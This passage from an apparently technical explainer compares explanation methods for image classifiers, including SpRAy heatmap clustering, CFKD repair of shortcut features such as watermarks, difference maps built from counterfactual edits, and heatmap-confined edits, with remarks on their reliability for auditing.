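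SpRAy was also unreliable at finding the watermark, although it was easy to see on individual heatmaps. Of the 30 serious faces SpRAy selected as having a bold watermark, only 20% did. A heatmap can therefore be clear enough to alert a person but too unreliable for sorting a collection. Delzer and Bender suspect that the rare groups were too small and too varied to form clusters. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew the boundaries by hand, already knowing which shortcut they were looking for.

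These heatmaps came from LRP or a closely related method, not from Grad-CAM. SpRAy can also use the relevance scores inside the network, before they are summed across channels to make a picture. Those scores can separate two properties in the same place, so the comparison, if anything, favors Grad-CAM pictures.

CFKD had an advantage because its teacher was a classifier trained on balanced data. Delzer and Bender intend this classifier as a stand-in for a human expert. When they gave the other four methods the true group labels, which is also unrealistic help, CFKD still had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine classifiers.

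Independent researchers have not yet confirmed this. The comparison's two authors also worked on the 2025 CFKD paper, and the CFKD scores that appear in both papers are identical. The follicle classifier's starting accuracy is 65.9% in one paper and 72.5% in the other, although the score after repair is 83.9% in both.

### Maps made from edits and edits confined by maps

Heatmaps and edits can also be combined. The simplest way is to subtract the edited image from the original, pixel by pixel, and display the size of the difference as a map. Delzer and Bender show such maps beside their edits of faces. The difference lies around the mouth when the classifier has learned to recognise a smile, and in the corner when it relies on the watermark.

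A difference map is sharper than a Grad-CAM map, which has a coarse grid, and it helps a viewer find a subtle change. But it also shares any faults in the edit. It will miss features that the generator can't draw, and any unintended change will look like part of the explanation. If the generator copies the photograph imperfectly, the map also includes the copying errors, so it is better to subtract the edited image from the generator's unedited copy than from the photograph.

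The map's brightness is a poor guide to importance, too. In the earlier example, an edit blackened a cuckoo's beak and moved its eye ring halfway from yellow to red. The ring caused three quarters of the change in the score, but the difference map would be brightest on the beak, where the pixels changed most. The map also loses the edit's main advantage, which is showing how a feature changed. A viewer can see that the beak changed, but has to go back to the two pictures to see that it went from yellow to black.

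Bender and colleagues used difference maps in the 2025 study to replace the human teacher. Someone first marks where the legitimate evidence lies, with a mask $M$ that is 1 in those places and −1 everywhere else. The program then computes

$$\sum_i M_i\,|x_i-\tilde{x}_i|,$$

where $x_i$ and $\tilde{x}_i$ are the values of pixel $i$ before and after the edit. If the changes add up to 40 inside the marked area and 25 outside it, the result is 15, and the program accepts the edit as a legitimate change. A negative result means that most of the change lay elsewhere. This worked on the squares, where the evidence and the shortcut occupy different areas. It would fail for a follicle's size or a lesion's tint, because the program checks only where the picture changed.

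The opposite combination uses a heatmap to limit which parts of the image can be edited. Mirror-CFE, the 2025 method described earlier, does this with a CAM heatmap when it adds fine detail to its pictures. The restriction can prevent unrelated changes, such as replacing the leaves while editing a cuckoo's head.

However, an edit confined to the heatmap's highlighted regions can't reveal anything the heatmap missed. If the heatmap misses the leaves, the edit will leave them unchanged, and the viewer may take this as further evidence that the classifier ignores them, even though the two explanations agree only because the heatmap constrained the edit. For an audit, it is safer to make the heatmap and an unrestricted edit separately first, then confine the edit to test a particular suspicion.
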